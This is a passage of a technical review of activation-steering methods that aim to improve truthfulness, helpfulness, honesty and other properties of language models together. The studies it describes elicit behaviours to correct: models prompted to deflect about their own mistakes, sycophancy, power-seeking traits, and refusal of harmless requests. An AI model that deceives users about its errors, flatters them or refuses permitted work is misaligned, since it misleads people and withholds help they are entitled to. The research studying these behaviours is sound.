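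The direction may control how the model writes about a source more than how strongly it favors accuracy. At a later layer, one end of the corresponding direction was associated with "according" and its translations, and the other with words such as "despite" and "unfortunately". Zahraei and colleagues therefore call it an "override direction", but the same analysis gave no interpretable words at the layer they steered. They did not report how steering affected refusals or the accuracy of the model's own factual answers, so they could have missed a side effect like the one in Llama 3.

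## Can both objectives be steered by keeping their directions apart?

Several methods are designed to steer for more than one property at once by giving each property its own directions, attention heads or tokens. They have improved truthfulness together with other properties, such as low toxicity, and have increased honesty with little loss of general helpfulness. But no experiment with these methods has steered for both rated helpfulness and truthfulness on TruthfulQA in the same run.

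### Why adding the vectors fails

The simplest way to steer for several properties is to add up their steering vectors:

x + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Ma and colleagues' weighted sums on selected heads are a version of this. At full strength, such a sum can make every property worse. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, added vectors for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All three scores on two-choice questions fell to between 43.5% and 48%, about what guessing would give.

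The angle between the two steering vectors is part of the problem. Suppose each vector has length 1 and is the gradient of its own property's score. If their cosine is −0.6, adding both raises each score by 0.4 instead of 1, because each vector cancels 0.6 of the other's effect. If their cosine is 0.8, adding both moves the activation 1.8 units along each direction, which may be past the point where the scores stop rising.

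The sum is also usually longer than any single vector. In Wolf and colleagues' analysis, the damage to unrelated answers grows with the square of the size of the change. The sum of three orthogonal vectors of length 1 has a squared length of 3, compared with 7.8 if their pairwise cosines are 0.8. Orthogonal vectors therefore do less damage than overlapping ones, but still three times as much as a single vector.

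### Separate attention heads

In *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control* (2024), Xiao, Wan and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by assigning each objective to different attention heads. They had found that steering whole layers improved each behaviour when they controlled it alone, but made all of them worse when they controlled several at once.

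The experiments used Llama 2 13B Chat and three tasks. The model had to correct a false premise in a question (209 questions), stay neutral when asked for a preference such as capitalism or socialism (120 questions), and answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (200 prompts). Correcting false premises is a form of truthfulness, and being willing to answer harmless requests is a form of helpfulness, so this method comes closest of those in this section to steering for both.

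The tasks also conflict. Xiao and colleagues scored neutrality by how often the model refused, and the harmless requests by how often it did not, so no fixed shift towards or away from refusal could improve both scores.

To find the heads for each task, they used path patching, which tests whether a head causes a behaviour. They paired each question with a minimally different one that leads to the opposite response, such as how to stop a Python process instead of how to kill one, and recorded every head's output on both. Then they reran the original question, replacing one head's output with its output from the other question and keeping everything else at its recorded value. A large change in the model's next-token scores meant that the head mattered for the behaviour. This causal test is better evidence for steering than probe accuracy.

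For each selected head, they fitted one bell-shaped distribution to its activations under the desired behaviour and another to those under the undesired behaviour. Steering maps an activation from its place in one distribution to the same place in the other:

x′ = μ₊ + Σ₊^½ Σ₋^−½ (x − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe the spread. In one dimension, if the undesired activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the desired ones have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 1 moves to 6, because both values are one standard deviation above their group's mean.

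Xiao and colleagues report that the model improved on all three tasks at once, about as much as when they controlled each task alone. They attribute this to each task needing few heads and the tasks sharing few of them. When a head mattered for several tasks, they pooled the data from those tasks, which merges the objectives in that head instead of separating them. This merging could be a problem for truthfulness and rated helpfulness, which shared more than half of their selected heads in Ma and colleagues' study, although that study selected many more heads and chose them by probe accuracy.

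Their measure also counts a response as willing if it contains no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a false or useless answer to a harmless request would count.

### How MAT-Steer works

Nguyen and colleagues' method, MAT-Steer (Multi-Attribute Targeted Steering), learns a steering vector for each property, along with a gate that sets how much of the vector each token receives. It acts on a single layer. With T properties, the activation a becomes

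a + G₁(a)·θ₁ + … + G_T(a)·θ_T

where θ_t is the vector for property t and its gate is

G_t(a) = sigmoid(w_t · a + b_t).

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so each gate is in effect a linear probe whose output sets the steering strength. If a token scores 2 for bias and −2 for toxicity, the gates are 0.88 and 0.12, so the token gets most of the vector against bias and little of the vector against toxicity. In a question about how immigration has harmed the job market, the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the".

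Nguyen and colleagues train the vectors and gates together by minimising four penalties. The main one, maximum mean discrepancy, is small when the steered activations from bad examples have the same distribution as the activations from good ones. If p and p′ stand for good examples and n and n′ for steered bad ones, it is

average k(p, p′) + average k(n, n′) − 2 × average k(p, n)

where k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/8) is close to 1 for nearby activations and close to 0 for distant ones. Suppose the good activations are −3 and 3 and the bad ones are both 0. The two groups have the same average, so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction to steer in. The discrepancy is 0.86, so training still has something to reduce. This penalty also works without paired good and bad answers to the same prompt.

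Two further penalties limit how often the method intervenes. One sums the squared gate values on good examples, which discourages unnecessary changes to their activations. The other sums the gate values on bad examples, so a gate opens only if the vector brings the activations much closer to the good ones. Nguyen and colleagues intend this second penalty to set most gates to 0, but the gates use a sigmoid, which never reaches exactly 0.

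The last penalty adds up the squared cosines between the vectors for different properties. It discourages overlap without forbidding it, and its weight in the best settings was only 0.1, compared with 0.8 or 0.9 for the penalties on the gates. It would have little effect on the vectors for truthfulness and rated helpfulness if they were as close to orthogonal as Ma and colleagues' directions, whose cosine of 0.18 has a square of only 0.03.

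After steering, the method rescales the activation to its original length. For example, adding (3, 0) to the activation (3, 4) gives (6, 4), which has a length of 7.2 instead of 5. Rescaling gives (4.2, 2.8). This keeps activations from growing when several vectors are added at once, but it also shrinks the second number, which the steering vector had not changed.

### What MAT-Steer improved

In their question-answering experiment, Nguyen and colleagues steered for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, low toxicity on Toxigen and low bias on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. All three scores are multiple-choice accuracies. LITO is a later steering method, and DPO stands for direct preference optimisation.

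| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA (%) | Toxigen (%) | BBQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 52.7 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| LITO | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| DPO | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

The three scores also rose together in the chat version of the model (by 8 to 11 points) and in Qwen2.5-7B (by 6 to 10). But because the answers are fixed, this test cannot show the trade-off with informativeness that Li and colleagues saw in free-form answers.

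Nguyen and colleagues removed the components one at a time and measured the effect on TruthfulQA.

| Version | TruthfulQA (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.9 | |
| No penalty on gates for good examples | 57.4 | 4.6 |
| No penalty on gates for bad examples | 58.1 | 3.9 |
| No orthogonality penalty | 59.7 | 2.3 |
| No rescaling | 59.9 | 2.1 |

The penalties on the gates mattered more than orthogonality. Adding the orthogonality penalty to the matching penalty alone gained 0.6 points, while adding the gate penalty for bad examples gained 2.9. The test set was half of TruthfulQA, about 400 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to 2.5 points and the smaller differences could be noise. Nguyen and colleagues report these ablations only for TruthfulQA, so the results don't show whether orthogonal vectors prevent steering for one property from interfering with another,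 which is the purpose of the orthogonality penalty.

The gates respond to content. On toxic sentences from another dataset, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates averaged 0.14. On neutral sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.08 and the others 0.12. The gates for truthfulness and bias were therefore slightly open on both kinds of text, so their vectors slightly steered the model in both cases.

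Nguyen and colleagues report that using their gates to choose which tokens to steer works better than steering all tokens, random tokens or only the last one. The size of the benefit is unclear because the unsteered scores in this comparison match those they report elsewhere for Qwen, while the MAT-Steer scores match those for Llama.

A separate experiment on helpfulness used HelpSteer to train five MAT-Steer vectors, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4o scored each answer on all five attributes, and the answer with the higher average won. MAT-Steer won 71.56% of comparisons with Inference-Time Intervention and 55.82% of those with LITO, the strongest competing method.

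These win rates compare answers by their average score for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An answer that scores 3, 3, 4, 2 and 3 would therefore beat one that scores 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, by 3.0 to 2.8, although it is less helpful and less correct. The method also had vectors trained to make answers more complex and longer. Every rival was a modified or specially prompted model, so the win rates don't show whether steering made the model more helpful than it was without steering.

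MAT-Steer never steered for TruthfulQA truthfulness and HelpSteer helpfulness together. Nguyen and colleagues used separate experiments with different settings, which the batch sizes confirm. At 32 examples per property, each batch had 96 examples in the question-answering experiment (three properties) and 160 in the HelpSteer experiment (five).

The HelpSteer experiment steered for helpfulness and correctness at once, but the two ratings are so closely correlated that success with both is little evidence about whether they conflict. A more informative experiment tested the three vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias on assistant-style requests from HH-RLHF, where GPT-4o preferred MAT-Steer's answers to LITO's 59% of the time. This suggests that truthfulness steering need not ruin ordinary answers, though again the experiment included no comparison with the unsteered model.

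On FaithEval, where a passage contradicts common sense, MAT-Steer scored 56.9%, compared with 51.2% for DPO. The paper's examples mark the passage's false claim as the wrong answer in one case (leaves grow at the top of trees to collect water) and as the correct answer in another (branches float because wood is magnetic). It is therefore unclear whether the higher score reflects truthfulness, which requires rejecting the false claims, or faithfulness to the passage, which requires accepting them.

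### Clipping, setting and orthogonalising

Ogasawara and colleagues change the geometry directly, without learned gates, in three steps. They first find the range of strengths over which each vector works. For a power-seeking vector in Llama 2 7B Chat, the score stopped falling at about −0.6 and peaked at about 0.5. They "clip" the vector's strength to this range and relabel the ends −1 and +1, so that full strength means the strongest useful steering for every property.

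The next step replaces pushing with setting. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, so one that already lies far along the direction goes further still. Their parametrised steering moves each activation x to a chosen position along a direction u of length 1:

x + (target − u · x) u

If the target is 3, an activation at 1 moves by 2 and an activation at 3 stays where it is. Applying the step a second time changes nothing.

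With two overlapping directions, though, the order matters, because setting the position along the second changes the position along the first. Let u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, and suppose the goal is a position of 1 along u₁ and −1 along u₂. Starting from (0, 0), setting the position along u₁ gives (1, 0). Setting the position along u₂ then gives (0.04, −1.28), which reduces the position along u₁ from 1 to 0.04. In the reverse order, the position along u₂ goes from −1 to −0.04.

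Orthogonalising, the third step, removes this dependence. Ogasawara and colleagues write the part of the activation that lies in the span of the directions as

z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

and set z₁ and z₂ instead of the positions. Changing one of these coordinates leaves the other alone, so the order no longer matters. In the example, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1 give the activation (0.4, −0.8).

That activation projects to only 0.4 on u₁ and −0.4 on u₂. The coordinates z₁ and z₂ are independent, but a probe along u₁ measures z₁ + 0.6z₂, so changing z₂ changes its output. To reach exactly 1 and −1, the activation would have to move to (1, −2), which is 2.5 times as far from the start. Setting two overlapping properties independently therefore requires a larger change, which carries more risk of general damage.

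The measurements are consistent with this. Ogasawara and colleagues took five pairs of traits whose directions had cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, and measured how much one trait's score varied when they changed the steering strength for the other.

| Method | Average variation in the score |
|---|---|
| Adding the vectors | 1.51 |
| Setting positions, measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Setting positions, measured trait last | 0.36 |
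| Setting coordinates, either order | 0.83 |

Setting a trait last fixes its position exactly, but its score still varied by 0.36. The angle between the directions can't cause that part of the interference. Wealth-seeking and short-sightedness also affected each other under every method, even though their directions are almost orthogonal (a cosine of 0.03).

Their leading example is warmth and sycophancy. They argue that a therapy chatbot should be warm without simply agreeing. They wrote 1,000 sets of replies that differ in warmth but not in substance, then tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warmer and less sycophantic at once. The table shows how often the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer in two-choice questions.

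| Steering | Sycophantic (%) | Warm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| For warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, vectors added | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, vectors added after orthogonalising | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, setting orthogonal coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Orthogonalising recovered about 13 points of warmth without making the model more sycophantic. But warmth was still 18.5 points lower than without any steering, so only one of the two objectives was met. The warmth vector was weak even on its own. It raised warmth by 4.5 points, which is little more than one standard error if there were 200 questions, as the percentages suggest.

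The published formulas don't explain the difference between 30% and 42%. Adding an amount to z₁ adds the same amount of u₁ to the activation, which is what ordinary steering does. The calculation behind the 42% must differ from ordinary addition in some way the formulas leave out.

Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the remaining interference to the data and the model. Even after they orthogonalised the directions, few of their examples lay in the warm, non-sycophantic region, and the average activation for sycophantic answers stayed close to the average for cold answers. They suggest that some examples contain both traits. Length is another possible cause, because the warmest reply was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of the sets.

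The same study also steered for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias together, on the benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues used.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA (%) | Toxigen (%) | BBQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 63.0 | 89.0 | 59.5 |
| Vectors added, unclipped | 43.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Vectors added, clipped | 54.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 |
| Setting positions | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Setting orthogonal coordinates | 78.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |

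The evidence for setting positions is stronger than the evidence for orthogonalising. Clipping prevented most of the damage, and setting positions turned a loss into a gain on all three tests. Adding orthogonalisation gave slightly lower scores than setting positions alone. In Qwen3 8B, setting orthogonal coordinates gave more control over a trait than adding vectors when the other trait was low, but less when the other trait was high.

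The gains are not comparable with MAT-Steer's. Ogasawara and colleagues could not fully reproduce that study's data split or adapt its code. Their unsteered model scored 89% on their version of Toxigen, compared with 48% for the unsteered model in the MAT-Steer study.

### Removing what style and truth share

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a conflict of the same form in *StyliTruth*, but between truthfulness and writing style instead of truthfulness and helpfulness. They found that steering a model towards Shakespearean English could make it state falsehoods. When asked which birds can add numbers as well as humans, a steered model named the parrot, the magpie and the canary.

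In heads where probes could detect both style and truth, the absolute cosine between the style and truth directions was larger than in other heads (p = 0.01), where the directions were close to orthogonal.

For each selected head, Shen and colleagues collected the activation differences between stylised and ordinary answers and extracted the K main directions in which these differences varied, which span a style subspace. In shared heads, they then subtracted the part of each true-minus-false difference that lay in this subspace and extracted K truth directions from the remainder, so every truth direction is orthogonal to every style direction.

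This order gives style priority. Suppose the style direction is s = (1, 0) and the truth direction is t = (−0.6, 0.8). Removing t's overlap with s and rescaling gives a new truth direction of (0, 1).

| Added to the activation | Change along s | Change along t |
|---|---|---|
| s + t | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| s + (0, 1) | +1.0 | +0.2 |

Truth steering no longer interferes with style, but style steering still moves the activation 0.6 units against truth. Removing the truth direction from the style vector instead would protect truth. Anyone using this approach for helpfulness and truthfulness would have to choose which to protect, or remove the overlap from both and lose some of each.

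The method also sets the steering strength separately for each token. It pushes the activation along each direction in proportion to how far the activation is from the average of the positive examples, so activations for tokens that are already truthful or Shakespearean change little.

The table gives results for Qwen1.5-14B-Chat answering a Chinese translation of TruthfulQA in the style of the 18th-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. The style score is the product of style strength, fluency, and how well the answer preserves the meaning. DRESS is an earlier method for steering style.

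| Method | Style score | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| No directions (K = 0) | 0.004 | 0.68 |
| DRESS | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| StyliTruth without separate subspaces | 0.110 | 0.32 |
| StyliTruth with a constant strength | 0.108 | 0.20 |
| StyliTruth | 0.155 | 0.50 |

Separating the subspaces raised both scores, as did adjusting the steering strength for each token, and the per-token adjustment had the larger effect on truthfulness. StyliTruth limits the loss of truthfulness from steering, but the steered model was still less truthful than the original. Among the rival methods, only LM-Steer preserved more truthfulness (0.60) than StyliTruth, and it barely changed the style (0.014).

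StyliTruth's lead over DRESS was smaller in the Shakespeare test, at 0.39 to 0.33. The main results are consistent with a test set of 72 questions, which would make this a lead of four answers. The lead in the Chinese test was 14 answers, about 2.4 standard errors.

Shen and colleagues argue that removing the style subspace loses a negligible share of the information about truth. They reason that if the truth differences are spread evenly over d dimensions, removing a style subspace of K dimensions loses K/d of that information, and that K is much smaller than d. However, the edited activations come from single heads, which have 128 dimensions in this model, and the best K was 64. By the same formula, removing the style subspace would discard about half of the truth signal in the heads edited for both style and truth. The method also edits some heads for truth alone, which may explain why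 it works despite this loss.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

A vector can also do less harm if it acts on fewer tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests this with honesty steering on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, both larger than the models in most of this research.

Its honesty direction comes from role-play. In each of 50 training scenarios, the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model replies under two system prompts, one ending with an instruction to report truthfully and the other with an instruction to deflect. The researchers train a logistic-regression probe to tell the two sets of replies apart. This is honesty in the strict sense, because the prompt contains the fact the model must disclose, and omitting it counts as dishonest.

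The probe gives both a direction and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. Uniform steering adds the vector to every token. The two selective methods change only the tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves these tokens to the same target position, while Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects each one across the boundary. The table shows the new positions of three tokens when the boundary is at 0, the target is 3 and uniform steering adds 4.

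| Position along the honesty direction | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

All three methods made the models much more honest under a system prompt that told them to deflect. On Llama, the best settings gave honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100. The same direction also worked outside the training scenarios, raising Llama's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and to 75.5% with the mirror method.

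The researchers measured how much steering reduced ordinary helpfulness with two benchmarks in which a model judges answers to general requests. MT-Bench scores answers in short conversations. AlpacaEval compares the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's, so a win rate below 50% means the judge preferred the unsteered answers more often. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

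Uniform honesty steering lowered results on all three benchmarks, even at the setting chosen as best, and performance collapsed at higher strengths. The mirror method preserved performance best. The target method preserved it on Qwen but not on Llama.

The researchers attribute the loss on Llama to the position of the boundary. Many tokens in ordinary requests unrelated to honesty fell near it or on the dishonest side. In the example above, a token at −0.1 moves 3.1 units under the target method but only 0.2 under the mirror method. A slightly misplaced boundary therefore does much less harm under the mirror method, which moves tokens near the boundary only slightly. However, the mirror method also improved Llama's honesty on MASK less than the target method did.

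The comparison with uniform steering doesn't hold honesty equal across methods. The researchers chose each method's setting to give the highest score for the trait while keeping at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence, which covers grammar and fluency but not usefulness. A weaker setting for uniform steering might have reduced helpfulness less.

Selective steering is also unlikely to make ordinary answers more helpful. It preserves helpfulness by leaving most tokens unsteered, so the best likely result on AlpacaEval is a win rate near 50%. The same paper also steers for compassion, which is closer to helpfulness, but it steers only one trait at a time. It doesn't test whether honesty steering makes answers more accurate.

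### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it separates | Training needed | Models | Did both objectives rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Activation Control (Xiao and colleagues) | Attention heads | Search for heads, fitted distributions | Llama 2 13B Chat | Yes for correcting false premises and answering harmless requests, by their account |
| MAT-Steer (Nguyen and colleagues) | Tokens and vectors | Learned vectors and gates | Llama-3.1-8B (base and chat), Qwen2.5-7B | Truthfulness rose with lower toxicity and bias; helpfulness was in another experiment |
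| Orthogonal parametrised steering (Ogasawara and colleagues) | Coordinates | Averages and a search for the useful range | Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3 8B | Truthfulness rose with lower toxicity and bias; reducing sycophancy cost warmth |
| StyliTruth (Shen and colleagues) | Subspaces within shared heads | Probes and extracted directions | Mainly Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | No: style rose but truthfulness fell, though by less than with most other methods |
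| Target and mirror steering (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*) | Tokens | A probe trained on 50 scenarios | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.6 27B | Honesty rose; the mirror method largely preserved helpfulness |

In the studies that allow a comparison, controlling how far each activation moves helped more than making the directions orthogonal. This makes sense for truthfulness and rated helpfulness, because their measured directions are already within about 11° of a right angle, which leaves little overlap to remove. Orthogonalising them also does little harm, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

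The helpfulness and truthfulness directions have a slight positive overlap that is worth keeping, which is the argument for methods that edit a shared subspace for both objectives. Separating directions is more useful when they conflict, as truthfulness and sycophancy do, but in those cases the steering is often meant to increase one at the other's expense.

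## Can a shared subspace be edited so that both objectives improve?

Researchers can look for a subspace that two directions share and steer within it, instead of keeping the directions apart. The closest test so far for helpfulness and truthfulness pairs faithfulness (agreement with the user's text and instructions) with factuality (agreement with the world). Faithfulness is narrower than helpfulness, but the two are related because an answer that ignores what the user wrote is seldom helpful.

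### The trade-off between factuality and faithfulness

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, found that methods built to improve either factuality or faithfulness often harm the other. They measured factuality on TruthfulQA. For faithfulness, they tested whether a model understood the relations between parts of a text, such as cause or contrast, using texts annotated with those relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank. The discourse score is the product of accuracy on targeted questions, accuracy on counterfactual questions, and consistency.

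| Llama 2 7B Chat | Discourse score (%) | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.4 | 57.6 |
| TruthX, built for factuality | 5.8 | 63.6 |
| Context-aware decoding, built for faithfulness | 20.0 | 54.2 |
| Fine-tuned on TruthfulQA | 12.7 | 62.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the discourse data | 23.7 | 46.1 |
| SPACE, built for both | 26.1 | 67.1 |

Each method built for a single objective raised one score and lowered the other. Fine-tuning had the same effect in a DeepSeek and a Qwen model. However, training on any narrow dataset can damage other skills. Wang and colleagues don't report scores on a third, unrelated benchmark, so their results don't show that these two objectives in particular conflict. Fine-tuning on the discourse data lowered informativeness by 7 to 13 points and truth by only 4 to 5, so the models may mainly have learned to give less complete answers.

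### How SPACE finds and edits the overlap

SPACE, the method in the last row, starts by training probes on every attention head, as Inference-Time Intervention does. It trains them on right and wrong answers from both datasets, then ranks the heads separately for factuality and faithfulness and keeps only those near the top of both lists.

The next step is to find a direction for each of these heads. A clustering algorithm groups the factuality activations and the faithfulness activations separately. Activations in the overlap between the two sets of clusters count as positive examples, and all others count as negative. The starting direction is the average of the positives minus the average of the negatives. Further training then refines it.

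This recipe does not obviously lead towards true or faithful answers. Suppose the factuality activations are spread evenly from 0 to 6 along a line, and the faithfulness activations from 4 to 10. The overlap, from 4 to 6, averages 5. The remaining activations, from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, also average 5, so the difference between the two averages is zero. Any direction would have to come from other negative examples, such as wrong answers outside the clusters.

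Finally, SPACE adds the directions to the model's activations, scaled as in Inference-Time Intervention. It adds the same vector to every token, although the paper calls this "dynamic" editing.

| Model | Discourse score (%) | True (%) | Informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 15.1 → 23.0 | 70.1 → 79.4 | 84.8 → 90.5 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 26.5 → 44.6 | 77.7 → 89.7 | 70.5 → 84.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 17.4 → 26.1 | 66.9 → 71.2 | 86.1 → 94.2 |

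All three scores rose in all three models. SPACE used 20% of the data for training, which leaves about 650 TruthfulQA questions for testing. With that many questions, only Llama's 4-point gain in truth is within two standard errors of zero. In three other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the discourse score rose by only about 2 points and the combined TruthfulQA score by 3 to 7.

The informativeness column is the most relevant to helpfulness. Inference-Time Intervention made LLaMA-7B and Vicuna more truthful but less informative, while SPACE improved both qualities in the same set of answers. Informativeness scores don't directly measure helpfulness, however, since a judge can find an answer informative but not useful.

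The discourse scores are harder to interpret. Before editing, Llama answered 79% of targeted questions and 27% of counterfactual ones correctly, while DeepSeek answered 21% and 84% correctly. If the two kinds of question have opposite answers, a tendency to favor "yes" or "no" could produce this pattern. SPACE raised accuracy on both kinds in every model, so a change in that tendency cannot explain the gains. But the test measures how well a model understands relations within a text, not whether its answers follow the user's instructions.

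It is also unclear whether the gains depend on the overlap. Wang and colleagues report that performance fell substantially when they edited every head on either list instead of only the heads on both, but this also makes the edit larger. If each list had 50 heads and 30 were on both, the method would edit 70 heads instead of 30 at the same strength. A fairer control would edit 30 heads from only one list. Inference-Time Intervention, which targets only truth, also raised both scores in DeepSeek, though by less than SPACE did (15.1 to 15.7 and 59.5 to 62.9).

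### Does the proof establish a shared subspace?

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a shared subspace must exist. They represent factual activations and faithful activations as two non-empty, closed, convex sets, F and G. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. They then assume that for every v in F, every u in G and every λ from 0 to 1,

λv + (1 − λ)u is in both F and G.

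This assumption already implies the conclusion that the sets overlap, because it places any blend of a factual activation and a faithful one in both sets. The rest of the argument, which uses a theorem about separating convex sets with a plane, is unnecessary.

The assumption also implies that the sets of factual and faithful activations are identical, rather than just overlapping. With λ = 1, the blend is v itself, so every factual activation is also faithful, and with λ = 0, every faithful activation is also factual. No activation could then be factual but unfaithful, which contradicts the trade-off the paper is meant to solve.

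Without the assumption, the sets may not overlap. For example, if the factual activations are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the faithful ones are the numbers from 2 to 3, both sets are closed and convex, but they share no points. The midpoint between 1 and 2 is in neither set. Finding out whether the sets overlap in a real model therefore requires measuring its activations.

The paper's measurements don't settle the question either. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on factual data, their plots showed its activations on the two datasets becoming more separate. But the datasets differ in subject and format, so the activations could separate even if the model represented correctness the same way in both. The method also relies on heads that carry both properties, but Ma and colleagues found that truthfulness and helpfulness can share more than half of their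 selected heads and still have nearly orthogonal directions.

### Combining shared and separate subspaces

MSRS (Multi-Subspace Representation Steering) uses both strategies. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, give each attribute its own subspace and add one that all the attributes share. The method builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains a small edit to the activations while leaving the model's weights alone. MSRS changes an activation h to

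h + Rᵀ · diag(m(h)) · (Wh + b − Rh).

The rows of R are the directions MSRS may edit. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along them, and Wh + b gives learned targets. The mask m(h) gives each direction a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of the distance to the target that the coordinate moves. If a coordinate is 1, its target is 5 and its mask value is 0.25, the coordinate moves to 2. MSRS edits only the last five tokens, and each gets its own mask values because the mask depends on the activation.

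The method finds the shared subspace by averaging the activations on each attribute's dataset and applying a singular value decomposition to these averages. It keeps enough of the largest directions to account for 60% of the averages' total size. It then removes these directions from each attribute's activations and takes the main directions of what remains as that attribute's own subspace. The method also removes directions already assigned to earlier attributes, so the order of the attributes matters.

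The averages include no comparison between good and bad answers. Suppose the average activation is (10, 1) on a truthfulness dataset and (10, −1) on a helpfulness dataset. The first direction, (1, 0), accounts for 91% of the total and becomes the shared subspace. It may reflect only what most prompts have in common, such as their format. Later training can make the subspace more useful, because R can move away from its starting point and training uses correct answers. But extraction alone does not find a direction that improves several attributes.

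During training, a penalty pushes the mask towards 1 for the shared subspace and for the subspace of the attribute in the current example, and towards 0 for the others. The mask can therefore learn to apply the edit that matches the kind of question. This is useful, but it is different from making a single answer both more helpful and more truthful.

Jiang and colleagues tested three combinations of attributes: truthfulness with low social bias, following instructions with refusing harmful requests, and helpfulness with coherence and brevity. None of these paired truthfulness with helpfulness. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy at choosing the one true answer on TruthfulQA rose from 27.5% to 34.9%, and accuracy on the bias test rose from 60.8% to 64.5%. In the third combination, helpfulness rose from 3.76 to 3.89 on a scale from 0 to 4, and coherence rose from 3.41 to 3.96.

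Higher multiple-choice scores did not always come with more truthful free-form answers. Jiang and colleagues chose to edit Llama at layer 15, where a judge rated 24.7% of its free-form TruthfulQA answers true and 76.8% informative. Editing at layer 3 gave lower multiple-choice scores, but the judge rated 32.3% of the free-form answers true and 91.2% informative.

A further experiment steered for up to ten attributes, including both truthfulness and helpfulness.

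| Number of attributes | TruthfulQA (%) | Helpfulness (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6 | 3.76 |
| 1 | 43.5 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 43.1 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 40.5 | 3.82 |
| 8 | 37.9 | 3.79 |
| 10 | 36.9 | 3.79 |

The rows for two to eight attributes average over random combinations, many of which contain only one of the two properties. Only the last row is certain to combine them, and almost all of the benefit is lost there. Jiang and colleagues blame strong attributes, such as refusal, which they say dominate the shared subspace. The number of edited directions also grew from 4 to 24, which may have contributed. In a separate test, raising that number from 8 to 20 lowered accuracy at choosing the true answer from 34.9% to 30.1%.

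Jiang and colleagues tested the shared part by holding the total number of directions fixed and varying how many were shared. Average performance was best with about 30% shared out of 8 directions, or 20% out of 12, and worse with none or all of them shared. Because this is an average over attributes, it could hide a loss in one of them. In another comparison with separate scores, dividing the space raised accuracy at choosing the true answer from 29.6% with an undivided space to 32.5%, but raised helpfulness only from 3.87 to 3.88.

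### Three objectives from one representation

*We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) addresses helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together. Its method, Adaptive Multi-Branch Steering (AMBS), runs a prompt through the model once, copies the final layer's activation into three pathways and adds a learned update to each. A penalty on the distance between the pathways keeps them close together. The pathways share a starting activation rather than a subspace found to serve all three objectives.

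The printed formulas describe something simpler than the name suggests. The update for pathway i is

Δᵢ = (bᵢAᵢ)Bᵢ + bᵢ

where bᵢ is a learned vector and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are learned matrices. None of them depends on the prompt, so Δᵢ is an ordinary steering vector. The model gets its scores for the next token by multiplying the final activation by a matrix W, which gives

W(h + Δᵢ) = Wh + WΔᵢ.

Each pathway therefore adds the same amount to a given token's score at every step, whatever the question. This could make cautious words more likely everywhere, but it could not favour "Paris" for one question and "Rome" for another. AMBS averages the log-probabilities from the three pathways to produce a single answer. According to the formulas, this is the same as steering with the average of the three vectors, much like Ma and colleagues' equal-weight sums.

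The reported results don't fit these formulas. If b is zero, the update is zero, and the model should behave like the unsteered model. Kashyap and colleagues score each system by adding its win rate for helpfulness to its truthfulness score, subtracting its rate of unsafe answers and dividing by three. The unsteered LLaMA-2-7B scores −3.4, but the version without b scores 39.3, so the tested system must differ from the one the formulas describe.

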